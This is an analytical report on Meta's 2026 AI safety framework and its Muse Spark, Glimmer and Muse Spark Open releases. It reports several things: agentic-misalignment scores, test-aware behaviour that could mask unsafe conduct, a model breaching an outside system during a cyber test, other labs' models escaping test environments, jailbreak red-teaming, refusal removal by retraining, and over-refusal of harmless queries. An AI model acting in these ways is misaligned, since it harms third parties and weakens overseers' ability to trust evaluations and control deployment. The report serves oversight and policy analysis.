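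Meta also promises to assess the risks of using frontier models internally. It says it is developing a procedure that will let employees report danger or breaches of the framework anonymously, and it promises to protect anyone who reports a breach in good faith. This protection is broader than SB 53's main whistleblower provisions, which cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. But every report ultimately goes to the Chief AI Officer and the Director, with no exception for complaints about either of them. SB 53 excludes an accused officer or director from the internal briefings it requires.

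### Passages that match the law

Several additions closely resemble SB 53, which Meta had cautiously praised, or the EU Code, which it had refused to sign.

| Subject | Meta in 2026 | Legal text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | At least 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | SB 53: more than 10²⁶, including the same kinds of later training | Meta also covers some models below the threshold |
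| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments for "relevant authorities" | SB 53: summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Meta adds "as appropriate" and names neither an agency nor a schedule |
| Dangers employees can report | "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" | SB 53: the same ten words | Meta promises regular updates to the employee; SB 53 requires monthly ones |
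| Redactions | Explain them as far as possible without creating undue risk | SB 53: describe and justify them as far as the reasons for secrecy permit | SB 53 also requires the company to keep the full text for five years |
| Review | Every twelve months, or when adequacy or adherence is "materially undermined", "whichever is sooner" | The Code: the same triggers and both phrases | The Code also requires an account of any departures from the framework |
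| Loss of control | Losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems | The Code: losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model | Meta adds containment, and limits the term to control that people cannot feasibly regain |

Some matches are stronger than others. The computing threshold had already appeared in SB 1047, so its presence here proves little by itself. The phrase about danger is much more specific, and in both texts the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk. The review clause matches the Code even more closely in structure. Meta copies the Code's distinction between the adequacy of a framework and adherence to it, as well as the instruction to consider how the company will develop and use models over the next twelve months. None of this was in the 2025 version.

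The wording therefore very likely came from these texts, directly or through an intermediary. One possible intermediary is a model framework, drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter, that METR (2025) released into the public domain in August 2025. A later edition has separate headings for review triggers, review contents and a changelog. A company could have picked up the Code's language from this framework without intending to comply with the Code.

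The wording also doesn't show why Meta wanted these provisions. Meta mentions neither law in its announcement or its change log, and presents the rewrite as a response to more capable models. The timing fits more than one explanation. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but Meta published the new framework three months later, on the day it launched Muse Spark. If Meta had been working only to the law's start date, it would have finished earlier. But if Muse Spark was its first model above the computing threshold, April is about when we would expect a framework written with SB 53 in mind.

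Meta's promise to send authorities summaries of internal risks is the best evidence that the law influenced the framework's substance. SB 53 requires such summaries from the developers it covers. Publishing test results can win a company customers or goodwill, but confidential summaries for a public agency bring few such benefits. Meta also writes that "evolving regulatory requirements" may prompt further preparedness reports. Given this evidence and the shared wording, Meta probably prepared the framework partly to comply with the law, though it might have made the same changes voluntarily.

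Meta adopted only parts of the Code. It used much of the Code's language on how a company should review and manage its own framework, but it still brings in outside experts only "where appropriate", whereas the Code normally requires independent evaluators. Meta's framework has no threshold for harmful manipulation, which the Code treats as a systemic risk, and Meta does not commit to sending the AI Office its framework or a full report on each model.

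## Muse Spark: closed release, high-risk findings and the return to open weights

Mark Zuckerberg was a prominent defender of open release, but he never promised to open every model. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would keep a model closed if its capabilities changed qualitatively and opening it seemed irresponsible. In his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published that July, he argued for openness on the grounds that more people could scrutinise an open model and that large institutions could use the same technology to hold off bad actors with less computing power. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business model.

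Zuckerberg's emphasis changed on 30 July 2025, eight months before Meta launched Muse Spark. In a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and works for each of them, he wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said his thinking had not changed much. He also gave a commercial reason for closing models, saying that few outsiders could run the largest ones, so sharing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

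### Llama 4 under the 2025 Framework

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after it published the 2025 Framework. It does not appear to have published a full assessment of Llama 4 under that framework. The model card describes tests related to chemical and biological weapons and to hacking, and concludes that the models do not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes, but it gives no test scores or risk level. Meta had made no firm promise to publish such results, so it did not break the framework's terms, but outsiders had no way to check how it had applied them.

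Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) compares newer models with Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models the company had released. Maverick scored 26.1% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The test's developers reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities.

Maverick's score does not make it a high-risk model. Answering questions about experiments is a long way from producing a weapon, and closed models available in April 2025 scored higher. But readers of a safety assessment would have wanted Meta to explain this score before it published the weights.

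### The first high-risk finding

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and made it available only through its own products, chiefly its assistant, Meta AI. It was the first model from the company's reorganised AI labs. *Life After Llama*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says Meta reorganised the labs after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark tests. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

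Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages, far more than Meta had published on the risks of Llama 4. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons and "moderate or lower" for cybersecurity and loss of control. After safeguards, it rated all three areas moderate or lower and approved the release.

Meta gave the high rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to at least one of its threat scenarios. It had not shown that the model would help someone carry out an attack. Muse Spark did far better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta also tested it on "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that might otherwise stop an attacker, and found that the best of three unnamed open-weights models did about as well.

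| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Best open-weights model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Biological threats | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Anyone could therefore already download a model that matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three tests. The 2025 Framework let testers count existing AI models in the baseline, so under it Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what those models could already do. Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk, which suggests that the April rewrite affected the rating, although Meta does not say how it would have rated the model under the old text.

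Meta relied on three kinds of safeguard. Meta AI refuses dangerous requests, other systems detect and deter people who keep trying, and Meta monitors long-term patterns of use. In testing, the deployed system responded safely to 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, the biological-weapons test for which Meta's framework requires at least 80%. The highest-scoring rival, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached 95.4%. The safeguards also made Meta AI less useful. Its faster mode refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark without the product's extra defences.

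The assessment left out two things that matter for later releases. Meta postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help expert groups develop new kinds of biological weapon, although it believed the risk might be similar. It also did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model to be dangerous, because users of a closed model do not have the weights. That was reasonable in April, but it meant Meta could not later use the report to justify an open release.

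### A score just inside the limit

Muse Spark did much worse on Agentic Misalignment, where it took harmful actions in 47.7% of simulated trials. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51.4%.

Muse Spark was therefore 2.3 percentage points inside the framework's limit of 50%. The framework is dated 7 April, one day before the launch, and Meta had been testing versions of Muse Spark regularly during training, so it could have known roughly how the model would score when it chose the limit. There is no evidence that Meta fitted the limit to the result, and the score was only one part of its judgement on loss of control. But Meta would have avoided the question by publishing the limit earlier.

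Meta presented the report as part of the launch on 8 April, but the published copy is dated 28 April. That may be the date of a revised edition.

### What outside testers found

The non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had developed several of the biology tests used on Muse Spark. An external team looking for ways around the model's restrictions found a handful that worked, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before the launch. But Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk made the decision on risk.

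Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen. The model often recognised that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave with ordinary users.

Meta then counted how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The model did so in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from Meta's internal ones, and almost never in the tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta found some effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

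This makes it less likely that Muse Spark concealed its knowledge of weapons, and Meta had rated that knowledge high risk in any case. The evidence is weaker for loss of control, where the rating depends partly on how the model tends to behave. Counting written remarks also misses any suspicion the model does not write down. Meta concedes that a sufficiently strategic model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

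### Muse Spark 1.1 reaches high risk in cybersecurity

In June 2026 Meta added Contemplating, a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents. Its risk ratings were the same as the earlier version's. Meta repeated only some of the earlier tests and assumed that the model's hacking ability had not changed, because users of the chat product could not connect the tools an attacker would need. Consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio helped design and interpret the biological testing.

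Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July, was a bigger step because Meta made it available through a programming interface (API), which lets outside developers build the model into their own agents and give it tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still rates the risk from chemical and biological weapons as high before safeguards, and adds that Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. Meta again judged that safeguards reduced every risk to moderate or lower.

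The table gives some of the main results, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison. All scores are percentages, and a higher score is safer only on BioTIER and MASK.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| HPCT | Practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens | 55.7 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises solved at the first attempt | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
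| CyberGym | Work on flaws in real software | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complex attack scenarios | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| BioTIER | Safe responses to dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1 | 95.7 | 90.1 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions by the model | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Muse Spark 1.1 had become very good at self-contained hacking exercises but still failed almost every complex scenario, where GPT-5.5 did far better. Meta would have had a strong case for a lower rating if it had measured its model only against what rivals already offered, so the cautious rating is to its credit. However, Meta writes in one place that it could not rule out the high level for cybersecurity, and in another that the model had demonstrated capabilities at that level.

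The Agentic Misalignment score fell from 47.7% to 1.1% in three months, which may mean that the new model is much safer. But the score on a separate test of situational awareness, which measures how well a model can identify its own circumstances, rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Muse Spark had already recognised public tests more readily than private ones, so a low score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

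Meta also had less control over the API than over its own assistant, because developers decide which tools to connect. It extended its refusal systems and monitoring to developers' traffic and advised developers to add their own restrictions. In one set of attempts to get help with cyber misuse, attackers succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5.

### Safety and commerce as reasons for closing the models

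The high-risk findings are an obvious safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed, because two of Meta's three safeguards work only on its servers. In its account of the launch, Meta writes that its internal review produced agreement on "deployment scope", but it does not say that anyone considered publishing the weights and decided against it for safety reasons.

The commercial case for a closed release is also well documented. Zuckerberg had told investors that sharing the largest models might mainly benefit competitors. *Life After Llama* links Meta's investment in Muse Spark to its product ambitions and notes that the closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama. By August Meta also had a coding agent competing for business customers, in a market where companies had begun to pay meaningful sums (Fortune, 2026).

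Meta gave a general explanation only in October. According to Kitson (2026), who cites Bloomberg in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang said that, for reasons of security and performance, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. Kitson does not specify whether "security" means protecting the public from misuse or protecting Meta's technology from rivals.

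Meta's later conduct suggests that safety was not its only reason for keeping Muse Spark closed in April. In October it opened Muse Spark 1.2, whose predecessor had reached the high risk level in more areas than the original Muse Spark. If biological risk alone had kept the April model closed, Meta would have needed much better safeguards, or a new judgement about the risk, before opening a later version. A commercial policy of keeping the newest models closed and opening older ones would explain the sequence without either. Both motives may have mattered, and both favoured keeping the model closed in April.

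### The breach during testing in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some accounts of the incident establish more than others.

- **Meta confirmed** that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside company running the test, had given the model access to the internet. In a statement quoted by The News, it said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" and that it was investigating.
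- **The Information reported**, citing unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had breached a company and altered its internal systems. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) points out that Meta had not named the model in its disclosure. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry likewise treats the identification as unconfirmed.
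- **Irregular disputed** the more alarming descriptions. It told Reuters that the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the incident was neither a "sandbox escape" nor a sophisticated cyber operation.

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had also revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune. Errors in setting up tests had therefore become an industry-wide problem.

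US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg on 7 August. She treated it as established that Muse Spark 1.1 was responsible and described the attack as autonomous (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for the model's instructions, complete transcripts and a time-stamped account of the incident. She also asked whether Meta had watched the test in real time, who could authorise tests with reduced safeguards, and whether Meta had told any federal agency. Her deadline was 7 September. Meta does not appear to have published a reply.

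The breach suggests that a model's poor results on difficult simulated attacks provide limited reassurance, since a real system may be much easier to break into than the simulated ones. It does not show that the safeguards on Meta's public products failed, because it happened in a test. It also does not overturn the cybersecurity rating. If the model was Muse Spark 1.1, Meta had already said that it might be high risk without safeguards.

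The incident is more directly relevant to loss of control, which Meta had rated moderate or lower. If the model mistook the outside system for part of its exercise, the main failure was in the test's boundaries. If it had identified the system as someone else's and attacked it anyway, the model's judgement was also at fault. The transcripts that Blunt Rochester requested could help show which happened.

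Meta does not appear to have revised its July assessment. The published copy is still dated 9 July and gives the same ratings, although the 2026 Framework calls for an updated report after a major incident. A breach before 9 July would have been evidence available to the people who approved the release, while a later one would have been a reason to review their decision.

### Muse Glimmer, a small open model

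Meta returned to open weights five days after the disclosure, when it released Muse Glimmer on 10 August. Zuckerberg published his essay in favour of putting advanced AI in everyone's hands the same day. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as Meta's first open-weights release since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier, and the first under Apache 2.0, a licence that places few restrictions on use.

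Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, or weights. Meta trained it partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. According to Verdict, Meta said it had evaluated Glimmer under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and specifically for an open-weights release. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

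That rating is plausible even though the larger model had been rated high risk. Artificial Analysis gave Glimmer 35 on its index of general ability, compared with 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Two other open models of the time scored 38. A weaker model may lack the dangerous abilities, so it matters less whether users can strip out its safeguards. Releasing the larger model's weights would be a harder test of the framework.

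### Muse Spark 1.2 becomes Muse Spark Open

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. Meta released them on 15 October, more than nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's launch announcement gave no safety reason for the wait.

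Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers and is available through several cloud services. The hardware may deter casual users, but a well-funded group could buy it, and others could rent computing power. Copies were soon outside Meta's control. The software company Unsloth, for example, offers a converted version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

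Meta acknowledged that open weights "carry their own considerations" and gave the model extra safety training for that reason. It reported strong safeguards in the risk areas it measured and said the model had met the thresholds for release. It referred readers to the model card for details and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta released the weights, which it could not take back, before publishing the full report that was supposed to explain why this was safe.

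The announcement does not establish how well the extra training withstands attempts to undo it. Meta encourages developers to customise the model, and PyTorch supported further training from the first day, both with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Most developers will use these methods for ordinary purposes, but someone could also use them to train away refusals where Meta cannot monitor it.

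Meta already had some idea of how capable such a person's copy would be. Its testers had examined a "helpful-only" version of each closed model, without the usual safety training, to see what it could do when it did not refuse. Without safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high risk level for biological and chemical weapons. A copy of version 1.2 without safeguards would probably be high risk too, unless that version was less capable in those subjects.

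Meta could still have followed its framework. Its testers might have found that the new training resisted determined efforts to remove it, or that version 1.2 did not reach the high level. Meta might also have changed the comparison and concluded that the model added little to the open models people could already download. That last justification would bring back the drifting baseline that Meta had partly removed in April. An assessment that included deliberate retraining, which the 2026 Framework requires for open models, would show which justification Meta relied on.

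It is also unclear which thresholds Muse Spark Open met. Meta said it had assessed the model under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but two months earlier it had assessed Glimmer under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta did not explain in the announcement whether it had renamed the April document or changed its rules.

### Muse Wonder and the models Meta held back

Meta already had newer models when it opened the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Constantin reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would open the weights. In October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it kept closed. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a model for agents that remember details and work through complex tasks.

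The closed release does not show how Meta rated Muse Wonder's catastrophic risks. Meta might have rated the model high risk before safeguards, as it did Muse Spark, or rated it moderate risk and kept it closed for business reasons. Wang cited security and performance, which is consistent with either possibility.

Kitson contrasts Meta's policy with Zuckerberg's suggestion, on the Sources podcast, that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. The contrast holds if "secret" means that the weights are withheld. If Zuckerberg meant models that a company uses only internally, Muse Wonder is not an example, because customers can use it.

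Meta is not publicly known to have withheld any model because of a risk rating under either framework. The known delays had other reported reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. According to Forkast, Meta vice-president Vishal Shah said the company had delayed the April 2026 release of its Muse agent, a consumer product with access to sensitive personal accounts, to improve security.

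The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the thresholds never stopped anything. Meta may have abandoned or reworked a model at an early stage without announcing it. Its promise to publish preparedness reports applies only to the frontier models it releases, so it would not cover a model that failed the tests and was never released.

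## Zuckerberg's case against slowing down, and the White House Accord

In his essay of 10 August 2026, four months after Meta published the 2026 Framework, Zuckerberg argues that AI is most dangerous when too few people have it. The essay is about "superintelligence", AI beyond human ability, which he expects people to be using within a few years. He accepts that each catastrophic risk he discusses is real, but he opposes almost anything that would delay a release. Under the Framework, however, Meta has to delay a release for as long as the model's risk stays too high.

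### The argument for giving everyone superintelligence

Zuckerberg's reasoning has five steps.

1. People have different values, and their interests often conflict.
2. No technical method can align one AI with all of those interests, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'.
3. If one person, company, government or AI held that much power, the results would be worse for everyone else.
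4. When many people and institutions have comparable power, they compete and keep one another in check, as they do in a democracy or a market.
5. Superintelligence is therefore safest when developers distribute it widely, so that the balance of power favours individuals.

He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but he expects that justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today if everyone had one.

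Even Platformer's hostile column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the danger of concentrated power "terrifying". Zuckerberg's argument is weaker where it moves from conflicting values to safety. People disagree about religion, taxes and schooling, but hardly anyone wants an engineered pandemic, and a developer doesn't need a theory of the good life to train a model not to help with one. Conflicting values are a good reason to let people direct their own agents on contested questions, but a poor one to doubt that society can agree on limits to catastrophic uses. Zuckerberg does allow for "important legal and safety boundaries", but he doesn't say who should set them.

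The fourth step also depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. They may in a lawsuit, where both sides argue the same case before the same judge, or in software, where a company can patch a flaw once it knows about it. But someone who releases a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to identify it, develop a treatment and deliver the treatment to a very large number of people. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. Those advantages help with designing a vaccine but much less with manufacturing and delivering it.

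Another objection is that Meta's plan might not distribute power very far. In Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees that open models matter but says only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed. If billions of people get access to superintelligence through agents that run on Meta's servers, Meta can still change or withdraw it. Releasing open weights addresses this objection better than offering a closed product does, but it also makes safeguards easier to remove.

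### What Zuckerberg concedes, and what he asks of governments

| Risk | What he accepts | What he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | One person with sole access to superintelligent hacking tools could break into almost any system | Labs give the government early access to models and help it secure critical infrastructure |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Abilities that help scientists design drugs could help others design harmful compounds | Labs keep reducing the risk; governments control physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments |
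| Loss of control | A self-improving AI could become more powerful than everyone else combined | People direct most of the world's computing power; labs watch such systems and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour |
| Foreign leadership in AI | Rivals can copy an innovation within months | The US keeps its export controls on chips and builds data centres and power plants faster |

The proposal for early access is the most substantial of these. Labs would share "intermediate training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved before training is complete) with the government and lend it engineers to find and fix weaknesses. Officials would see a model well before the developer publishes the report that SB 53 requires at release. But they would have no power to stop the release, and Zuckerberg prefers close collaboration to "a rigid process and review timeline". A checkpoint may also lack abilities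 that the model acquires later in training, so the finished model would still need testing.

Zuckerberg supports chip controls, so he doesn't oppose all state restrictions on AI, but these controls slow Meta's foreign competitors. Platformer points out that many of his proposals suit Meta commercially, including faster construction of data centres and legal protection for distilling rivals' models. The proposals may still be right, but their benefit to Meta makes them poor evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

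Zuckerberg is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. He describes a dilemma in which a lab that does not give its AI substantial computing power for this purpose "will inherently fall behind", but an AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. At that rate, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would slightly outmatch the other 99%.

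Zuckerberg proposes that labs and cloud companies reserve the "significant majority" of their computing for people's own goals. By his own figures, this alone would not preserve a balance of power. It would work only if others could copy the improvements before the leader pulled too far ahead, or if several labs reached self-improvement at about the same time, a possibility he mentions.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, sounded more alarmed than Zuckerberg in November. *Facing Legal Pressure And Industry Alarm* (Hassan, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and called for immediate advances in safety. Zuckerberg had written that an AI directing its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself", as long as the balance of power favours people. The two statements are compatible, since Wang was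 talking about a process without constraints, but his gives less support to waiting to see what happens.

### Three passages beside the 2026 Framework

| Subject | The August essay | The 2026 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a powerful model inside the lab | The "most dangerous scenario", however much a lab justifies it by citing safety | Meta must not release a model if its risk remains above moderate after safeguards |
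| Biological risk | Attacks have been rare; "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge | Meta acts on test results before release, as it did when it rated Muse Spark high risk as a precaution |
| Delay | A policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead | A release waits until the safeguards are good enough, however long that takes |

The best way to reconcile them is to read the essay as advice on public policy and the Framework as Meta's rule for itself. Meta could then hold back its own model, but the state should not force every lab to wait. This reading fits some passages better than others.

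It works well for delay, because if Meta holds back a model for three months, Google and OpenAI can carry on and the United States need not lose its lead. Zuckerberg also accepts that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking longer over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". It would work less well if Meta had the best American model and a Chinese lab was close behind. A delay by Meta would then be the national delay he warns about, but the Framework bases release on the model's remaining risk, whichever country is ahead.

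The biology passage is harder to reconcile. Zuckerberg also says that labs should keep working to reduce the biological and chemical risks of their models, so by "our strategy" he may mean society's policies rather than Meta's tests. But his reason for waiting is relevant to the tests too. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. A more capable model changes little if attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out. But if the reason is that few people have the skill, the past is a bad guide, because the model could supply that skill, and Meta's own biological tests exist to measure whether it could.

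Also, waiting for examples makes sense only for harms that start small. Regulators can learn from the first thousand cases of a new kind of fraud, but the first engineered pandemic might already be a catastrophe. Platformer makes the same objection and finds nothing in the essay about harms that society could not correct by trial and error.

The reconciliation fails for the passage about keeping models inside the lab, because there Zuckerberg is criticising what labs decide for themselves. He could be objecting only to companies that use a dangerous model privately, since they may gain a great deal of power from it, while a company that locks the model away gains little. He might also count a closed product as sharing, since anyone with access to Meta AI could use Muse Spark. These readings remove most of the conflict, but it remains if a model's safeguards fail and Meta keeps using the model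 internally, which the Framework seems to allow, subject to access controls and a risk assessment. Meta could resolve this by forbidding internal use of any model it considers too dangerous to release, except for safety work.

### The board's promised role

In the same essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta "is implementing" a structure that lets its independent board of directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar and thought an industry-wide version would be useful.

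This would change the April arrangement, which leaves a model's risk rating to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If directors had to approve the criteria, Wang could not relax a threshold on his own to release a model. It is less clear whether they could block individual releases. They could if they reviewed models before launch and had the right to reject them. A review months later would help the company learn from a mistake, but would come too late to undo it if the model's weights were open.

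It is unclear whether the board has this power yet, because Zuckerberg described a change in progress and gave no date. The new rule may be in the differently named framework that Meta cited when it opened Muse Spark 1.2 in October.

Even when the change is complete, the board will not be fully independent of Zuckerberg. Shareholders elect the directors, and he controls a majority of the votes. He acknowledges in the essay that Meta is a founder-controlled company. Directors can still resist him, and a resignation in protest would be embarrassing, but he could replace a board that repeatedly blocked his releases. Outsiders could judge the arrangement better if Meta published the criteria and the directors' findings on each release.

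### The September post: competition and liability

A month later, the debate had shifted to whether labs should slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a three-step safety plan that included a coordinated slowdown by companies and countries. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly supported it, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

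Zuckerberg (2026) answered the other leaders on X on 15 September, without naming them. He wrote that every lab already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models at a safe pace. He said labs have the incentive because people will not want agents that don't do what they ask, and because labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) treated the post as an apparent break with the other leaders.

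He also gave examples of Meta acting alone. It had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking others to do the same. It already used independent evaluators in several areas, and it had committed most of its computing power to serving people. He said other labs could "just do this too".

The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a later release for the sake of safety without being told to. But the agent had access to people's private accounts, so poor security would have directly harmed its customers, and competition works well when the people choosing a product are the ones it might harm.

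Catastrophic misuse is different because the victims are mostly people other than the user. Someone who wants help with a weapon would prefer an agent that faithfully pursues its user's goals. Ordinary customers might avoid a company known for helping terrorists, but they can hardly compare how well models prevent such misuse when they choose an assistant. They may also dislike the safeguards, since they notice when Meta AI refuses a harmless question but might never see the benefit.

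Zuckerberg's own essay gives another reason for doubt. In August he wrote that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history, that a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that a lab which held back from self-improvement would fall behind. If so, a lab that slows down alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage, and an agreement could be worth having even if every lab wanted to be careful. The post doesn't address this problem. A slowdown would also have drawbacks, especially if labs in other countries ignored it, but these are arguments against a particular agreement and don't show that each lab has enough reason to be safe without one.

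Some of Meta's own staff favoured coordination. Platformer reported that Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government in July for a framework to slow AI development.

### Why liability fails for the largest harms

Liability can deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. In a hypothetical case, a firm whose total assets are worth $1.5 trillion would earn $2 billion from a release that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm.

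| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Expected loss, at a 0.1% chance | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expected result | Loss of $8 billion | Gain of $0.5 billion |

The firm releases the model even though the expected harm is five times the gain. It can do this without being ignorant or malicious, because its shareholders cannot lose more than they have. The firm therefore leaves out of its calculation $8.5 trillion of the possible harm, which falls on other people.

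More generally, let $B$ be the gain, $p$ the probability of the catastrophe, $H$ the harm and $W$ the most that the firm can lose. Society gains on average from the release if

$$B > pH,$$

while a firm that cares only about money releases the model if

$$B > p\,\min(H, W).$$

With the figures above, releasing the model does society more harm than good on average at any probability over 0.02%, but the firm would hold it back only above about 0.13%. Between those two probabilities, the firm would still release the model, even though the law makes it liable for everything it owns.

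Liability also gives the firm too little reason to invest in safeguards. Suppose another $1 billion of work would halve the risk. Society would save $5 billion in expected harm, but the firm would save only $0.75 billion, so it would not do the work.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the title of a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. He showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities. In an earlier article, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), he gave this as one of two reasons for setting safety rules in advance. The other was that the injured party might never sue successfully. He also gave two reasons against such rules. Companies often know more about their own activities than regulators do, and a system that has to act only after someone has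 been harmed costs less. Both of these points matter in AI, where expertise is concentrated in the labs.

For smaller harms, Zuckerberg is right about liability. If the same release had a 3% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the firm could pay in full. It would therefore face an expected loss of $3 billion and hold the model back, as society would want. Meta also has reason to take lawsuits seriously. Platformer notes that four US states are seeking $1.4 trillion from the company over the dangers its platforms pose to children. That sum is only a claim, but it is close to the entire worth of the firm in the example.

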